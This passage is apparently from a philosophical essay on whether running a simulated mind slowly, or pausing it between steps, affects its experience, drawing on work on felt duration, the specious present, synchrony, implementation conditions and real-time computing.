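On the four answers above, the slowed person has a headache at some time or other. Ramezani (2014), in *Causal Event Networks*, proposes a set of postulates on which the person would have none. He treats consciousness as a network of computational events linked by cause and effect, and suggests that it comes in quanta. Each quantum can contain only a limited number of computations in sequence, and consciousness also requires a minimum density of computation. Speeding up the whole system changes nothing, but slowing it down uniformly eventually destroys consciousness.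 If N is the largest number of sequential events that a quantum may contain, and ρ is the lowest permitted number of them per second, then no quantum can last longer than

T = N / ρ.

With made-up figures of 100 events and 200 events a second, the limit would be half a second. The postulates don't include real figures, but Ramezani supposes that the minimum density is a universal constant, at least in order of magnitude. One step a year would presumably fall far below that minimum.

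He argues for this partly by saying that it is difficult to imagine a moment of transition, such as the flow of water, lasting an hour. But a slowed person's moments don't seem to them to last an hour, so this difficulty doesn't arise in their case.

He also describes a machine that runs at normal speed, slows almost to nothing, then runs at normal speed again. He thinks this is much like switching a brain off and on. If we gradually speed up the middle stretch, it eventually contains enough events to bridge the gap, and the three stretches join into one. This assumes that the slow stretch originally contained no experience. Someone who thinks speed is irrelevant will say the stretches were never separate.

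It is also unclear what the proposal should count. A programmer could simulate the same brain with 10,000 steps per simulated second or with ten million, and it would be strange if that choice decided whether the person had a headache. Ramezani partly avoids this problem by counting the output of an integrated cluster of processes as a single event, but he then needs a principled way to identify clusters. The proposal also implies that at some speed the person must start complaining of a headache that isn't there, which is the consequence Chalmers's argument was meant to make unattractive.

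Ramezani's postulates, which he does not claim are correct, are best read as showing what a theory needs if slowness is to destroy experience. He points out that a failure of synchronisation couldn't explain the loss, because the parts stay in step when everything slows down at the same rate, so the absolute rate has to matter. Salom takes the opposite position. In his argument about classical physics, he states as a lemma that a computer running a closed simulation with conscious agents can be arbitrarily slow, as long as it has enough memory.

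Physical time could also have a more moderate role. Campero and colleagues cite work by O'Ritchie and Klein on real-time computing, in which correct timing is part of the task. An airbag controller fails if it reaches the right decision ten seconds after the crash. But the crash sets that deadline, whereas nothing outside a closed simulation sets a deadline for the simulated mind.

### Brains that stop and start again

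Human brains sometimes shut down and recover. To repair the arch of the aorta, surgeons may use a procedure called deep hypothermic circulatory arrest, in which they cool the patient to around 18°C, stop the heart, and leave the brain without blood flow for about 20 to 40 minutes. At such temperatures the electroencephalogram, which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, can go completely flat. Most patients wake up with their memories and personality, but longer arrests carry a higher risk of stroke and other brain damage, particularly beyond about 40 minutes.

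These recoveries are good evidence that a person's memories and character don't depend on unbroken electrical activity. The connections between neurons and other slow-changing structure must be enough to preserve them. In this respect the cold brain resembles a paused computer, but some neurons may still be firing when a scalp recording is flat, and the brain's chemistry continues slowly and does damage.

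The resemblance is weaker when it comes to experience. Surgeons anaesthetise their patients before cooling them, so the arrest, unlike Shiller's pause, doesn't interrupt an experience midway. The cold also doesn't preserve the brain's exact momentary state. A nerve impulse lasts about a millisecond, and the pattern of impulses at the start of the cooling is gone by the end. After warming, the brain starts up from its structure, more like a computer rebooting from its disk than one carrying on from the next step.

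*Consciousness, brains and the replica problem* (2007) denies that a self survives such an interruption. It argues that because the same neural hardware is consistent with more than one conscious pattern, any transient shutdown of brain activity irreversibly ends the existing self and replaces it with a new one. The testimony of recovered patients can't refute this, because a replacement would have the same memories. If the gaps in a slow simulation counted as shutdowns, each simulated second would involve 10,000 successive selves. That would affect who has the headache, but it wouldn't show that the headache isn't felt. The premise also seems too weak to support the conclusion, since the old pattern might return even if the same hardware could have run others.

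These recoveries also have the same limitation as Shoemaker's frozen regions, because the patient's brain works at the normal rate for years before and after the pause, whereas the slow simulation never runs more than a tenth of a millisecond of the person's life without interruption. A comparable experiment would stop a brain after every tenth of a millisecond, preserve the position and motion of every ion, and then let it continue. Nobody can do this, and if somebody could, the subject would report normal experience whether or not there had been any, for the same reason that the simulated person would.

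### Does ordinary experience come in frames?

If ordinary consciousness already consisted of separate flashes, gaps in a simulated mind would be less worrying. In 2003, Rufin VanRullen and Christof Koch helped to revive the idea that perception is discrete. Mogensen's *Welfare and Felt Duration* describes some of the evidence since then. On film, a turning wheel can seem to spin backwards because the camera records it at intervals, each time just short of a full rotation. People can see the same illusion with the naked eye in constant light, which suggests that the visual system also takes samples.

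Herzog and colleagues (2020) showed people a stream of vertical lines, some with small sideways offsets. Two offsets in opposite directions cancel out if they occur within 450 milliseconds. But when there are three, at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds, only the first two cancel, although the second and third are much closer together. A window that slid continuously should have combined the second and third. This suggests that vision updates at intervals, after processing windows of around 450 milliseconds.

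Other researchers connect the frames with the brain's alpha rhythm, which runs at 8 to 12 cycles a second, so each cycle lasts about a tenth of a second. When the rhythm is slower, people are worse at telling successive stimuli apart. Mioni and colleagues (2020) report that when they sped up the rhythm with electrical stimulation, people judged durations to be longer, and when they slowed it down, people judged them to be shorter. A tenth of a second is much shorter than 450 milliseconds, so if there are frames, these experiments may not be measuring the same ones. White reviewed the evidence in 2018 and found it unpersuasive.

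Even if experience comes in frames, there may be no gaps between them. Mogensen points out that the content of experience could change in jumps while experience itself never stops, the way a liquid crystal display keeps showing one image until it refreshes. Herzog and colleagues write as if there were gaps between conscious percepts, but Mogensen thinks their evidence doesn't support this. He does allow that we could have such gaps without noticing. An experience of continuous pain might not itself be continuous, just as an experience of something red is not itself red.

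None of this does much to support experience in a computer that ticks once a year. Neurons are active throughout a perceptual window, whether they are sustaining the present percept or preparing the next one, but the computer does nothing for a year between steps. If anything, the long windows are evidence against the idea that experience occurs in single transitions. On the assumptions used here, 450 milliseconds corresponds to 4,500 steps. If a conscious percept takes that much processing, one transition is far too little for one, and at a step a year the smallest unit of visual experience would span 4,500 years of clock time.

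### Is a slower pain worse?

Suppose a simulated person has one minute of severe pain, and the operator runs the simulation a thousand times slower than normal. The minute takes 16 hours and 40 minutes on the operator's clock. Is that worse for the person than the same minute at normal speed?

Mogensen separates clock duration from two kinds of subjective duration. Judged duration is how long someone believes the pain lasted. It doesn't seem to matter in itself, since a person who has six minutes of pain and thinks it was five is no better off. Felt duration is the conscious experience of time passing at a certain rate. Mogensen argues that no known account of felt duration makes it plausible that felt duration determines how bad a pain is, though many people find that view natural. On that view, the slowed minute would be no worse.

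On one account, felt duration depends on how fast we think relative to events around us. This would explain why people in car accidents report that time slowed down, but Mogensen sees no reason why a pain should be worse just because the sufferer was thinking faster. On another account, felt duration is the number of perceptual frames. He objects that a mind with continuous experience seems possible, and it is unclear how many frames such a mind would have. If each unbroken period of consciousness counts as one frame, eight hours of pain would be no worse for that mind than one second. Counting no frames, or infinitely many, makes comparisons of duration go wrong in other ways.

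He then considers a case that persuades many people that clock duration is irrelevant. Probes record all the activity in Simone's nervous system throughout her life. After her death, people use the recordings to simulate her life repeatedly at different clock speeds, so some runs finish in under an hour and others take decades. Every run feels the same from the inside, so Simone's pains and pleasures seem to contribute equally to her welfare in each one.

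Mogensen asks what "the same from the inside" means. To compare two runs, we have to match the moments of one with the moments of the other. Matching them by the clock makes the runs differ greatly, while matching them by subjective time assumes that subjective time is what counts. A third option is to allow any one-to-one matching in which the subject can't tell the matched moments apart. Mogensen objects with the example of a mind with almost no memory that feels a constant pain for one second, compared with the same mind feeling the same pain for two. The function f(t) = 2t pairs every moment of the shorter pain with an indistinguishable moment of the longer one, yet the longer pain is intuitively worse.

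A computational functionalist can ask how many steps the longer pain took. If it took 20,000 steps and the shorter one took 10,000, the steps can't be matched one to one, and the functionalist can agree that the longer pain is worse because there was more of it. If it took the same 10,000 steps at half the speed, it is just a slowed pain and no longer obviously worse. The example seems compelling partly because the number of steps is left unspecified. Mogensen could reply that matching by steps assumes that steps are what counts. That seems right, and neither side has a neutral way to match the two pains.

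Another defence of equal welfare appeals to computational equivalence. Every run of Simone's life carries out the same computation, and standard models of computation measure its length in steps, not seconds. If the mind is such a computation, how long it takes to run should be irrelevant to the mind. Mogensen replies that this argument "fetishizes a well-known limitation" of abstract models. A model can leave out time even if time matters to the mind. Critics of computational theories of mind have long complained about this omission, and defenders usually answer that they can add assumptions about how long the brain takes for each operation.

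In a discussion of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter named Michael objected that a model without physical time need not be incomplete, and asked what important observation about consciousness it fails to explain. Mogensen answered that it fails to explain why experience unfolds in time. He added that he was only criticising one argument for ignoring clock time, not arguing that clock time matters. Michael's objection has some force, because a slow run also unfolds in time, with its states in the right order, so Mogensen's answer doesn't show that the rate matters. But Mogensen is right that leaving seconds out of a model can't show that they don't matter.

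Even if clock duration is the right measure of a pain, we still have to know how much clock time the pain fills, and that depends on when it occurs. Suppose the operator slowed the minute by lengthening the gaps. If pain occurs only in the transitions, the slowed minute contains the same amount of pain by the clock as the fast one, spread over a longer time. If pain occurs in the held states, the slowed minute contains about a thousand times as much. But when the processor itself runs slowly, without a break, for the whole 16 hours and 40 minutes, there is a thousand times as much pain even if it occurs only in the transitions. Mogensen acknowledges in a note that if conscious percepts are brief flashes with unconsciousness in between, one might deny that the faster and slower runs of Simone's life contain different amounts of experience by the clock.

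If held states hurt and clock duration is what matters, then an operator who paused a simulation in the middle of a headache on Friday evening and resumed it on Monday morning would have inflicted some 60 hours of pain, of which the person would remember a few seconds. Few people would accept this, and rejecting either view avoids it. Pruss's frozen processor gives at least an intuitive reason to think that held states don't hurt, and there is little argument for the opposite view, so longer gaps alone are a poor reason to count a pain as worse. A slow processor that never pauses is a harder case, because there Mogensen and the computational functionalist disagree about the value of clock time itself.

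## Must the parts of one moment of experience exist together in physical time?

When people hear a tune, they seem to hear more than the note sounding now. The previous note is still present to them in some way, and they already expect the next one. Philosophers use the term "specious present" for the short stretch of time that we experience as now. Murray Shanahan quotes two classic accounts of it in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*. William James compared the present to a saddle-back rather than a knife-edge, because it has some width and we look out from it in both directions. Edmund Husserl distinguished an impression of what is immediately present, a retention of what has just passed, and an expectation of what is about to come. James could conceive of a consciousness without any width, like a glow-worm's spark that lights only the point it covers, but he doubted that it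 would allow a very developed practical life.

If a moment of experience lasts for some time, the physical events behind it can happen at different times. In a brain they are a fraction of a second apart, but in a simulation that takes one step a year they could be centuries apart. Someone who doesn't object to gaps in themselves might still think that the parts of a moment have to exist together, and that a slow computer prevents this.

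### Chord and Arpeggio

The computer scientist Bennett (2026), in *A Mind Cannot Be Smeared Across Time*, gives this worry a precise form. He treats the content of a moment as a set of ingredients, each of which is a yes-or-no fact about the underlying physical state. A window is a run of consecutive physical states that belong to the same moment. The ingredients can then occur in the window in two senses:

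- Each ingredient is true at some time in the window (for every p there is a time u at which p is true).
- All the ingredients are true at the same time in the window (there is a time u at which every p is true).

The two conditions differ only in the order of "every" and "there is", but the second is stronger. Suppose a system has three possible states, a, b and c. Ingredient p is true in a and c, and ingredient q is true in b and c, so both are true only in c. If the system goes straight from a to b, p and q both occur in the window (a, b), but never at the same time.

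Bennett states two rival postulates about experience. Under Chord, a moment is experienced only if its time window contains an instant at which all its ingredients are true, like the notes of a chord. Under Arpeggio, each ingredient must be true at some point in the window, and some moments are experienced even though no instant contains all their ingredients. The first version of the paper called these postulates StrongSync and WeakSync. Both give only necessary conditions, so a system could satisfy Chord and still have no experience.

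The theorem is that the two conditions are not equivalent, and the three-state example is enough to prove it. Bennett acknowledges that the algebra does not show which postulate is true, so the claim in the paper's title holds only if Chord does. Chord is also easier to reconcile with the specious present than it may look. If hearing one note as following another depends on a trace of the earlier note in the brain, then the trace and the new note can both exist at one instant.

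### What a long gap does to a moment

While the computer holds state 5,000 of the closed simulation for a year, every fact about the grid stays true. If all the ingredients of a moment of experience are facts about state 5,000, they exist together at every instant of the gap, however long it lasts.

Suppose instead that the ingredients belong to different states, with p true only in state 1 and q only in state 1,000. Chord then rules out the experience at every clock speed. Arpeggio allows it only if both states fall within the window. At normal speed the states are a tenth of a second apart, so a half-second window can cover both. At one step a year they are nearly a thousand years apart, so no half-second window can cover both.

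| | All ingredients in one complete state | Ingredients in different states |
|---|---|---|
| Chord | Possible at any clock speed | Impossible at any clock speed |
| Arpeggio | Possible at any clock speed | Possible only while the window covers them all |

So if the simulation changes one complete state at a time, a slow clock could prevent experience only under the more permissive postulate, not under Chord, and only if the window has a fixed physical length.

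The window may not have a fixed length. Bennett counts physical time by change, so if nothing changes there is no next instant. (This definition rules out Shoemaker's total freeze.) His definitions let us count changes in the simulation alone or in the whole world. If we count only changes in the simulation, a year-long gap adds no instants, and the slow run is the same sequence as the fast one. If we count changes in the rest of the world too, traffic, weather and atoms keep adding instants throughout the gap, and a window with a fixed number of instants soon closes.

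His Proposition 1 gives some support to the first. It shows that a higher-level description can stay the same through any number of physical changes. If a million different physical states in a row all make p true and the next one makes it false, then in a vocabulary that contains only p, nothing happens until the last change. A year of outside traffic can likewise count as a single tick at the level of the grid. But the proposition is about levels of description, and it doesn't show that anybody experiences that tick as one moment.

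### Does a register that only holds its value take part?

Many computers could not update the whole grid at once. Suppose a single processor updates the grid's million cells one after another. Each cell's next number depends on its neighbours' old numbers, so the processor has to keep the old grid intact while it writes the new numbers into a second copy. The parts of the new state therefore come into existence at different times. This spread in time occurs within a transition, so lengthening the gap between transitions does not increase it.

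Once the processor has written the last number, the complete new grid is in memory. Bennett proves a general version of this in his Proposition 2. An ingredient is persistent if, once it becomes true in a window, it stays true until the window ends. If every ingredient is persistent and each one becomes true in the window, they are all true together once the last one does. A number in memory is persistent as long as nothing overwrites it, so a sequential computer can apparently satisfy Chord.

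Yet Bennett concludes that under Chord a strictly sequential computer cannot have any experience that needs two or more simultaneous contributors. In his argument, an architecture has concurrency capacity c if at most c contributors are ever active at the same instant. If an experience needs n contributors active together, and c is less than n, the contributors can take turns but are never all active at once. A strictly sequential machine has a capacity of one.

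The two results are compatible because they concern different ingredients. "This cell contains a 7" can stay true while the processor works elsewhere, whereas "the processor is updating this cell" is true only during the update. Whether a sequential computer satisfies Chord therefore depends on whether a cell that merely holds its value contributes to the moment. Pruss, who places experience in the transitions, would presumably say that it doesn't. If it doesn't, a sequential computer fails to satisfy Chord whether it makes a billion updates a second or one a year. A machine with a separate circuit for every cell could update the whole grid on one tick, so it would satisfy even this demanding version of Chord at each tick, even if the ticks were a year apart.

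There is some reason to count held values. A register inside a processor keeps a voltage on its output wires even when its value isn't changing, and the circuits it feeds would produce a different result if that voltage were different. The case is weaker for a number in main memory, which affects nothing until the processor fetches it. Bennett grants that real machines are not perfectly sequential at the physical level, and that the practical question is which scale of concurrency matters. Until that question is answered, his theorem can't be used to judge any actual computer.

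He proposes comparing two systems that behave alike, one that updates its parts together and one that updates them in turn. The test would measure, in each system, the shortest window in which all the ingredients occur and the shortest in which they coincide. Chord predicts that experience tracks the second measurement, while Arpeggio allows it to track the first. Engineers could take both measurements, but the two systems give the same reports by design, so it is hard to see how anyone could tell which was conscious.

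### Evidence from synchrony in the brain

Bennett cites three findings in favour of Chord:

- Lucia Melloni and colleagues (2007) used masking, in which a second stimulus can keep people from consciously seeing a first. When people did see the stimulus, distant areas of the cortex briefly synchronised their gamma rhythms (fast electrical oscillations). Local activity was similar whether they saw it or not.
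- Marcello Massimini and colleagues (2005) stimulated the brain with magnetic pulses and recorded the electrical response. In non-REM sleep, the response was strong near the stimulated site but failed to spread.
- Adenauer Casali and colleagues (2013) turned the complexity of such responses into an index, which tracks people's level of consciousness across waking, sleep, anaesthesia and disorders of consciousness.

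Bennett says that these findings do not prove Chord. He takes it as a working hypothesis because they make Arpeggio less attractive to him.

The findings do suggest that activity in separate areas isn't enough and that the areas must be coordinated. But coordinated activity need not all occur at one instant. A gamma cycle at 40 hertz lasts 25 milliseconds, and two rhythms can be locked together with a constant delay between them. The sleep experiment tested whether signals get from one area to another, which takes time. Someone who rejects Chord could accept all three findings and add to Arpeggio a requirement that the ingredients influence each other.

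The evidence also comes entirely from brains running at their normal rate. An accurate simulation of a synchronised brain would reproduce the synchrony in simulated time, however slowly the computer ran. Melloni's experiment can't show whether that synchrony would still support experience if each cycle took 250 years.

### How large can one moment be?

A later preprint adds such a requirement to Chord. Bennett (2026), in *Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness*, supposes that the ingredients must exchange influence within the window as well as coincide. If two sites have to exchange signals, a signal must be able to go out and another come back within the window's length θ. At least one of the two journeys then takes no more than θ/2, so signals of maximum speed v can connect sites at most vθ/2 apart. Where messages pass through intermediate sites, the distances add up, and the diameter D of the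 whole system satisfies

D ≤ κvθ.

Here κ is half the number of hops between the two sites furthest apart in the network. It equals 1 if all sites communicate through a hub, and ½ if every site communicates directly with every other.

With a window of 20 milliseconds and signals at 10 metres a second, the limit is 20 centimetres for a hub and 10 centimetres for direct connections. Bennett puts the diameter of a human brain at about 15 centimetres, so the brain would fit within the limit for a hub but not the one for direct connections. With a window of 50 milliseconds, which he also uses, it would fit within both.

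He supports the bound with a toy model in which a moment counts as integrated only if every required exchange finishes in time. Integration collapses near the predicted sizes. The model shows that the limit still holds when delays are random, but it assumes that exchange is required, so it can't be evidence that consciousness needs exchange.

If the window θ is 20 milliseconds by an ordinary clock, a machine that takes one step a year can't complete even one exchange within it, no matter how small the machine is or how fast its wires are. But Bennett denies that θ is a universal constant. It has to be long enough for the exchange and, where persistence brings the ingredients together, no longer than the ingredients last. He estimates that cortical states persist for 10 to 100 milliseconds.

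Slowing the whole simulation lengthens both limits by the same factor, so it can never eliminate the permitted range between them. Suppose that in a real brain the exchange takes 15 milliseconds and the ingredients last for 50. In the simulation these become 150 steps and 500 steps, so at one step a year the window must be between 150 and 500 years long. Bennett's treatment of ant colonies is consistent with this. Signals in a colony move at about a centimetre a second, but pheromone trails may last for hours, so he finds that a colony ten metres across can meet the size limit. He still doubts that such a colony is conscious, because the ingredients may not coincide and the colony may lack other structures his theory requires.

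He argues that in AI systems in data centres, the ingredients may never be true together, because the hardware updates only a fraction of the model's numbers on each clock cycle. This objection isn't about distance either, since signals cross a data centre in microseconds, well inside any plausible window. The argument works only if holding a value doesn't count, because a number that the hardware isn't updating still has its value. His use of persistence elsewhere in the same preprint suggests that holding a value can count.

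### Shiller's conditions on the hardware

Derek Shiller approaches a similar issue from functionalism. In *Implementational considerations for digital consciousness*, he proposes several conditions that a machine may have to meet to properly implement a mind's organisation, three of which are especially relevant here.

The most important requirement is continuity, which means that whatever plays a functional role must keep existing and stay made of mostly the same material. Ordinary computers tend to violate this by moving values between memory cells. Even the grid with two copies has this problem, because the cells that hold the mind at one step hold only the previous grid at the next step.

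Causal integration requires the parts to bring about their own changes. A neuron releases chemicals that act directly on its neighbours, whereas a number in memory does nothing until the processor loads it, alters it and stores the result. Anyone who accepts this requirement has a principled reason to deny that values held in memory contribute to a moment of experience.

The remaining condition limits material complexity, meaning how much one has to know to tell from the hardware what state a part is in. Shiller compares a brain to an army, whose state one can partly see from a satellite, and a computer to a corporation, whose state depends on paperwork in many offices.

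A slow clock makes none of these worse. If the state stays in the same memory cells, it persists continuously even through a gap of a thousand years. What the operator does during the gap could matter more. Copying the state to a disk, using the memory for something else and later loading the state into another machine would break continuity, even if the interruption lasted only a second. Shiller also considers a condition that the hardware for the next part of a computation be settled in advance. A paused simulation would violate this condition if its operator hadn't yet decided where to resume it.

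Engineers could remove some of these faults without changing the program. They could reserve fixed memory cells for each part of a neural network, or use chips that store each connection's strength in the same place they use it. Shiller finds the case for each condition somewhat weak on its own, and relies largely on intuitions about strange machines such as his Brain Transducer. The conditions are plausible reasons to doubt that a simulation on an ordinary computer would be conscious, and they apply equally when the computer runs at full speed.

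### One physical time grain

Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory gives physical time a more definite role. It holds that a conscious system has one spatial and one temporal grain, those at which its parts have the greatest integrated effect on one another, and that coarser or finer descriptions of the same system do not correspond to further experiences. Proponents expect the temporal grain of a human brain to be perhaps tens to hundreds of milliseconds.

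A slow clock might affect the grain, as a simple machine shows. Two switches each copy the other's position once an hour and otherwise stay as they are. From one second to the next, a switch's position almost always depends only on its own previous position, so the pair is hardly integrated. Over an hour, each switch's position depends on the other's, so under the theory, the relevant grain would be an hour. Slowing the machine to one exchange a year would lengthen that grain to a year without necessarily removing the integration.

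Real computers also contain electronics that work much faster than the simulated steps. The theory applies to these physical parts, so the grain it selects might be unrelated to the program's steps or the simulated person's sense of time.

The theory's proponents argue that a silent neuron still contributes to experience if it could have fired, because its silence affects what happens next. A neuron disabled by a drug does not contribute in the same way. By this reasoning, a register that is only holding a value can count as contributing, as long as it can still affect the other parts of the system.

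### A computer spread across the stars

It is harder to say what "together" means when a computer's parts are far apart. In *Are mental states nonlocal?*, Stoica (2021) imagines a computer spread across space stations orbiting different stars, with two bits on each station. The stations exchange radio signals, so a single operation can take thousands or millions of years. If any classical computer can have mental states, this one should be able to. Stoica asks whether its mental life would go on continuously or only when a bit flips.

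If the machine flips one bit at a time, a single flip seems far too simple to support happiness or sadness, so the bits that aren't changing presumably matter too. But the bits are too far apart to influence each other at any one instant, so the mental state at that instant would depend on bits that have no contact with each other. Stoica argues that a unified experience can't arise from such isolated facts under classical physics, and that minds would need something nonlocal, most plausibly quantum effects.

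He considers the objection that a gas's temperature also depends on widely separated particles, yet isn't mysterious. He replies that temperature acts only locally, for example on the mercury in a thermometer, whereas an experience is unified in itself. Anyone who doubts that experience is unified in this strong sense can reject the argument at this point. Another reply is to deny that a mental state exists at a single instant. If unity consists in the parts influencing one another over time, the stars have enough time to do so. The specious present makes this reply natural but doesn't prove it.

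The argument also applies to the brain, as Stoica accepts. At any single instant, two neurons on opposite sides of the head can't affect each other. So even if he is right, his argument is a problem for all classical physical minds, and it counts no more against a slow computer than against a fast one.

Relativity raises a separate difficulty, which also affects Chord. Observers in relative motion can disagree about which distant events are simultaneous. For two stars 100 light years apart, observers whose speeds differ by 30 kilometres a second along the line between the stars disagree by three to four days. They may therefore disagree about whether two bits that far apart ever had certain values at the same time. In a computer 30 centimetres across, the disagreement is about a tenth of a trillionth of a second and hardly matters.

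Slowness reduces this difficulty, because a disagreement of a few days matters little if the bits stay still for thousands of years. Stoica also notes that the problem disappears if each change can causally influence the next, because all observers then agree on the order of the changes. A computer meets this condition if it flips one bit, sends a signal and only then flips another.

### Language models that stop between words

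Operators can already pause a language model between two tokens for any length of time, and Shanahan points out that the pause has no effect on its eventual output. The same hardware may do something entirely different in the meantime. Shanahan is referring to chatbots of roughly the early 2024 type, without added features such as memory between conversations.

Shanahan argues that nothing in a language model's architecture rules out an experienced present that includes some past and future, so any experience it had need not be a series of isolated instants. The model has access to the conversation so far when it computes the next token, so information about the past affects its current computation, which also predicts what comes next. In Bennett's terms, the earlier words persist and can all be in memory together, whereas the intermediate results for a single token arise in sequence, and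 the machine may discard some before it computes others. Chord might therefore allow an experience that depended on the words but not one that depended on all those intermediate results.

Shanahan also thinks a language model's experience would vary more from moment to moment than a human's. An animal's perceptions usually resemble those of a moment earlier, because the world around it changes smoothly. He compares human experience to a string of white pearls with slight variations. A language model's would be more like a necklace of randomly assorted colours, with no stable background against which to notice change.

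He doubts, however, that we have to choose between the saddle-back and the glow-worm for these systems, since talk of how time feels may not apply to them. That doubt is reasonable for a chatbot, which has no body and doesn't live among lasting objects. It is less convincing for a simulated person in a simulated world, who would hear tunes, catch balls and describe the passing of time as we do. An operator could still pause that person's life as easily as a chatbot's reply.

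## Why does it matter how fast the surrounding world runs?

Events in an ordinary street continue between a computer's steps, unlike a chatbot conversation, which stays where it stopped until the user returns. Suppose a simulated mind sees and hears such a street through a camera and a microphone, and the operator runs it at a thousandth of normal speed. If a simulated second takes 10,000 steps, the computer now takes one step every tenth of a second. When a passer-by speaks for three seconds, the computer takes only 30 steps, which amount to three milliseconds of the mind's life, about the length of three nerve impulses. If the microphone supplies one reading per step, the mind gets 30 readings of the whole sentence, too few for anyone to follow speech. An ordinary telephone line would carry about 24,000. Even if the mind understood the sentence and began to answer half a simulated second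 later, the passer-by would have waited more than eight minutes.

The operator can avoid this by replacing the street with a simulated one and slowing it by the same factor.

| Event in the street | Its length in the mind's time if only the mind is slow | Its length in the mind's time if the street is equally slow |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence of 3 seconds | 3 milliseconds | 3 seconds |
| A conversation of 10 minutes | 0.6 seconds | 10 minutes |
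| A night of 8 hours | about 29 seconds | 8 hours |
| A year | about 8 hours 46 minutes | 1 year |

In general, let one second of the mind's life take k seconds of physical time, and one second of the world's history take r seconds. An event that lasts d seconds in the world then lasts

t = (r / k) × d

seconds for the mind. A real street has r = 1, so a large k shrinks everything that happens there. When r equals k, the two cancel and t equals d, whether k is a thousand or a billion.

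Slowing the mind and its world by the same factor keeps their relative timing unchanged. This matters for understanding speech, because a listener has to recognise each sound while it lasts and remember the start of a sentence until the end. Both abilities depend on how long the sounds last compared with the listener's own mental processes. The slowed mind in the real street fails at both because the sounds are a thousand times too short relative to its mental processes.

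### When only the mind stops

A pause has the same effect. Suppose the operator stops the computer for an hour just as a bus pulls up. If the mind is watching a real street, its next camera reading comes from an hour later. To the mind, the bus instantly vanishes, the shadows jump, and the person who was talking is gone. If the mind is instead watching a simulated street that stops with it, there is no jump, because the next state shows the bus only a tenth of a millisecond further along.

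We can see why by splitting the simulation into a mind, m, and a world, w, each with its own rule:

m(n+1) = A(m(n), w(n)),
w(n+1) = B(w(n), m(n)).

Both equations use the same step number n, and neither mentions seconds. With a real street, the first equation becomes

m(n+1) = A(m(n), w(tₙ)),

where tₙ is the physical time at which the computer takes step n. A change in the schedule now changes what the mind receives, so the argument from unchanged states no longer applies.

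A simulated street also has to stay synchronized with the mind. If the two ran on separate computers and the operator paused only the mind's, the bus would vanish just as before. An engineer can prevent this by making each computer wait for the other before it continues, which is impossible with a real street.

The operator could record the passer-by's sentence and play it to the slowed mind over 50 minutes, and the mind would hear it perfectly well. An hour's lecture would take about six weeks. But a recording can't replace a live conversation, because the passer-by's next remark depends on an answer that hasn't come yet. Playing catch would be impossible for the same reason, though a patient correspondent could still exchange letters with the slowed mind.

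### A fast brain and slow speech

The same problem came up in 2012 for minds that run too fast. *PZ Myers on the Infeasibility of Whole Brain Emulation*, a LessWrong thread, reposted a blog post by Myers, a biologist who had worked with zebrafish brains. Myers mostly argued that brain tissue is hard to preserve in a lifelike state, but he also objected to speeding up a simulated brain. He argued that its operator could set any time scale, but the inputs from outside would then be wrong, and a brain with no inputs would go insane.

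Some commenters thought Myers had misunderstood computation, since a powerful enough computer can run any simulation faster than real time. Others replied that the operator could speed up a virtual environment along with the brain. Myers took this to require a model of the whole universe, vastly sped up. The commenters answered that the brain would need only convincing surroundings, not every particle in them. One of them granted that Myers's objection would work against a fast brain meant to deal with the ordinary world, and typed a sentence with dots between the letters to show how normal speech would sound to a brain running at double speed.

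Myers was right about the mixed case, but he was wrong to treat it as the only one. The joke also makes double speed look worse than it is. To a mind running at double speed, a three-second sentence would seem to last six seconds, and a 200-hertz voice would sound an octave lower, at 100 hertz. People can usually follow a recording slowed by that much, so a mind can probably tolerate a small mismatch. At a thousand times normal speed, however, the sentence would seem to last 50 minutes, and the voice would vibrate once every five seconds, far too slowly to hear as sound.

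An operator can slow a fast simulated mind to the speed of the world around it by inserting gaps between steps, but can't speed up a slow one whose computer is already running at full speed.

Minds running at different speeds would have the same difficulty with each other. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* discusses the economist Robin Hanson's reasoning about simulated people, whom he calls ems. Running one em twice as fast as another takes about twice the computing power but about the same memory. As long as computing is the main expense, halving an em's speed nearly halves its cost, which is a reason to run some ems slowly. Once memory is the main expense, slowing them further saves little. Some ems might live whole lives while others were beginning a thought. Each could have a normal social life with ems of its own speed, but hardly any with the rest.

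### Speed and intelligence

In "Fast Thinking", an essay in his 1987 book *The Intentional Stance*, Daniel Dennett argued that intelligence requires speed. He was responding to John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese produces Chinese answers by following written rules. Dennett argued that the man's slowness matters, though philosophers often treat it as a detail, because an intelligent creature has to pick out what is relevant in a changing environment soon enough to look after itself. For example, a program that works out how to avoid a falling rock helps the creature running it only if it finishes before the rock lands.

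This is a good reason to deny that the slowed mind is intelligent in practice when it is in the real street, but a poor one when the street is simulated and equally slow, because simulated rocks then take as long to fall, compared with its thoughts, as real rocks do for us. The requirement also concerns only intelligence. A person who always reacted too late would be helpless but could still be in pain, so showing that lateness removes experience would take a separate argument.

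### Pac-Man and the television beam

In *Computing in the nick of time*, Ritchie and Klein explain real-time computing using the example of Pac-Man for the Atari 2600, a home games console.

The round dots that Pac-Man eats in the arcade game are rectangles on the Atari. The console had no memory set aside for the picture, so its processor had to supply the background while the television's electron beam was drawing it. The display chip was designed for backgrounds whose left and right halves match, but Pac-Man eats the dots unevenly, so the program had to change the chip's settings after the beam had drawn the left half of a line and before it began the right half. The beam drew a line every 63.6 microseconds. Because the processor was slow, the programmers could manage nothing better than an elongated lozenge.

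A change made too early or too late would spoil the picture. Ritchie and Klein conclude that real-time computing requires accurate timing, which is different from speed. Engineers describe this requirement using three kinds of deadline. Missing a hard deadline is a total failure of the system. With a firm deadline, an occasional miss is acceptable, but a late result is worthless. With a soft deadline, a late result loses some of its value. By these definitions, catching a ball has a firm deadline and answering a question in conversation has a soft one.

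Ritchie and Klein argue more broadly that correct timing is part of such a task. A list of operations in the right order doesn't explain how the console plays Pac-Man, because another program could perform a correct series of operations and still miss the beam. One objection is that this reasoning would make every engineering constraint, such as cost or beauty, part of the task. They reply that an ugly, expensive adding machine still adds correctly, whereas a real-time system that misses its deadlines has failed at the task itself. Another objection is that we could include the time in the answer, so the computer's task is to produce the pair (A, T), where A is the result and T is when it is due. They reply that stating when a result is due doesn't explain how a machine reliably delivers it on time.

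They also suggest that the brain may be a real-time computer of this kind, with deadlines set by the world it acts in. That is plausible for much of what brains do. For example, someone crossing a road has to judge a gap in traffic before it closes.

### Does the timing have to be absolute?

Ritchie and Klein describe real-time computing as sensitive to the absolute time at which operations happen. But they also say that a system's deadlines depend on its own hardware and on the other components it deals with, which suggests that the timing is relative.

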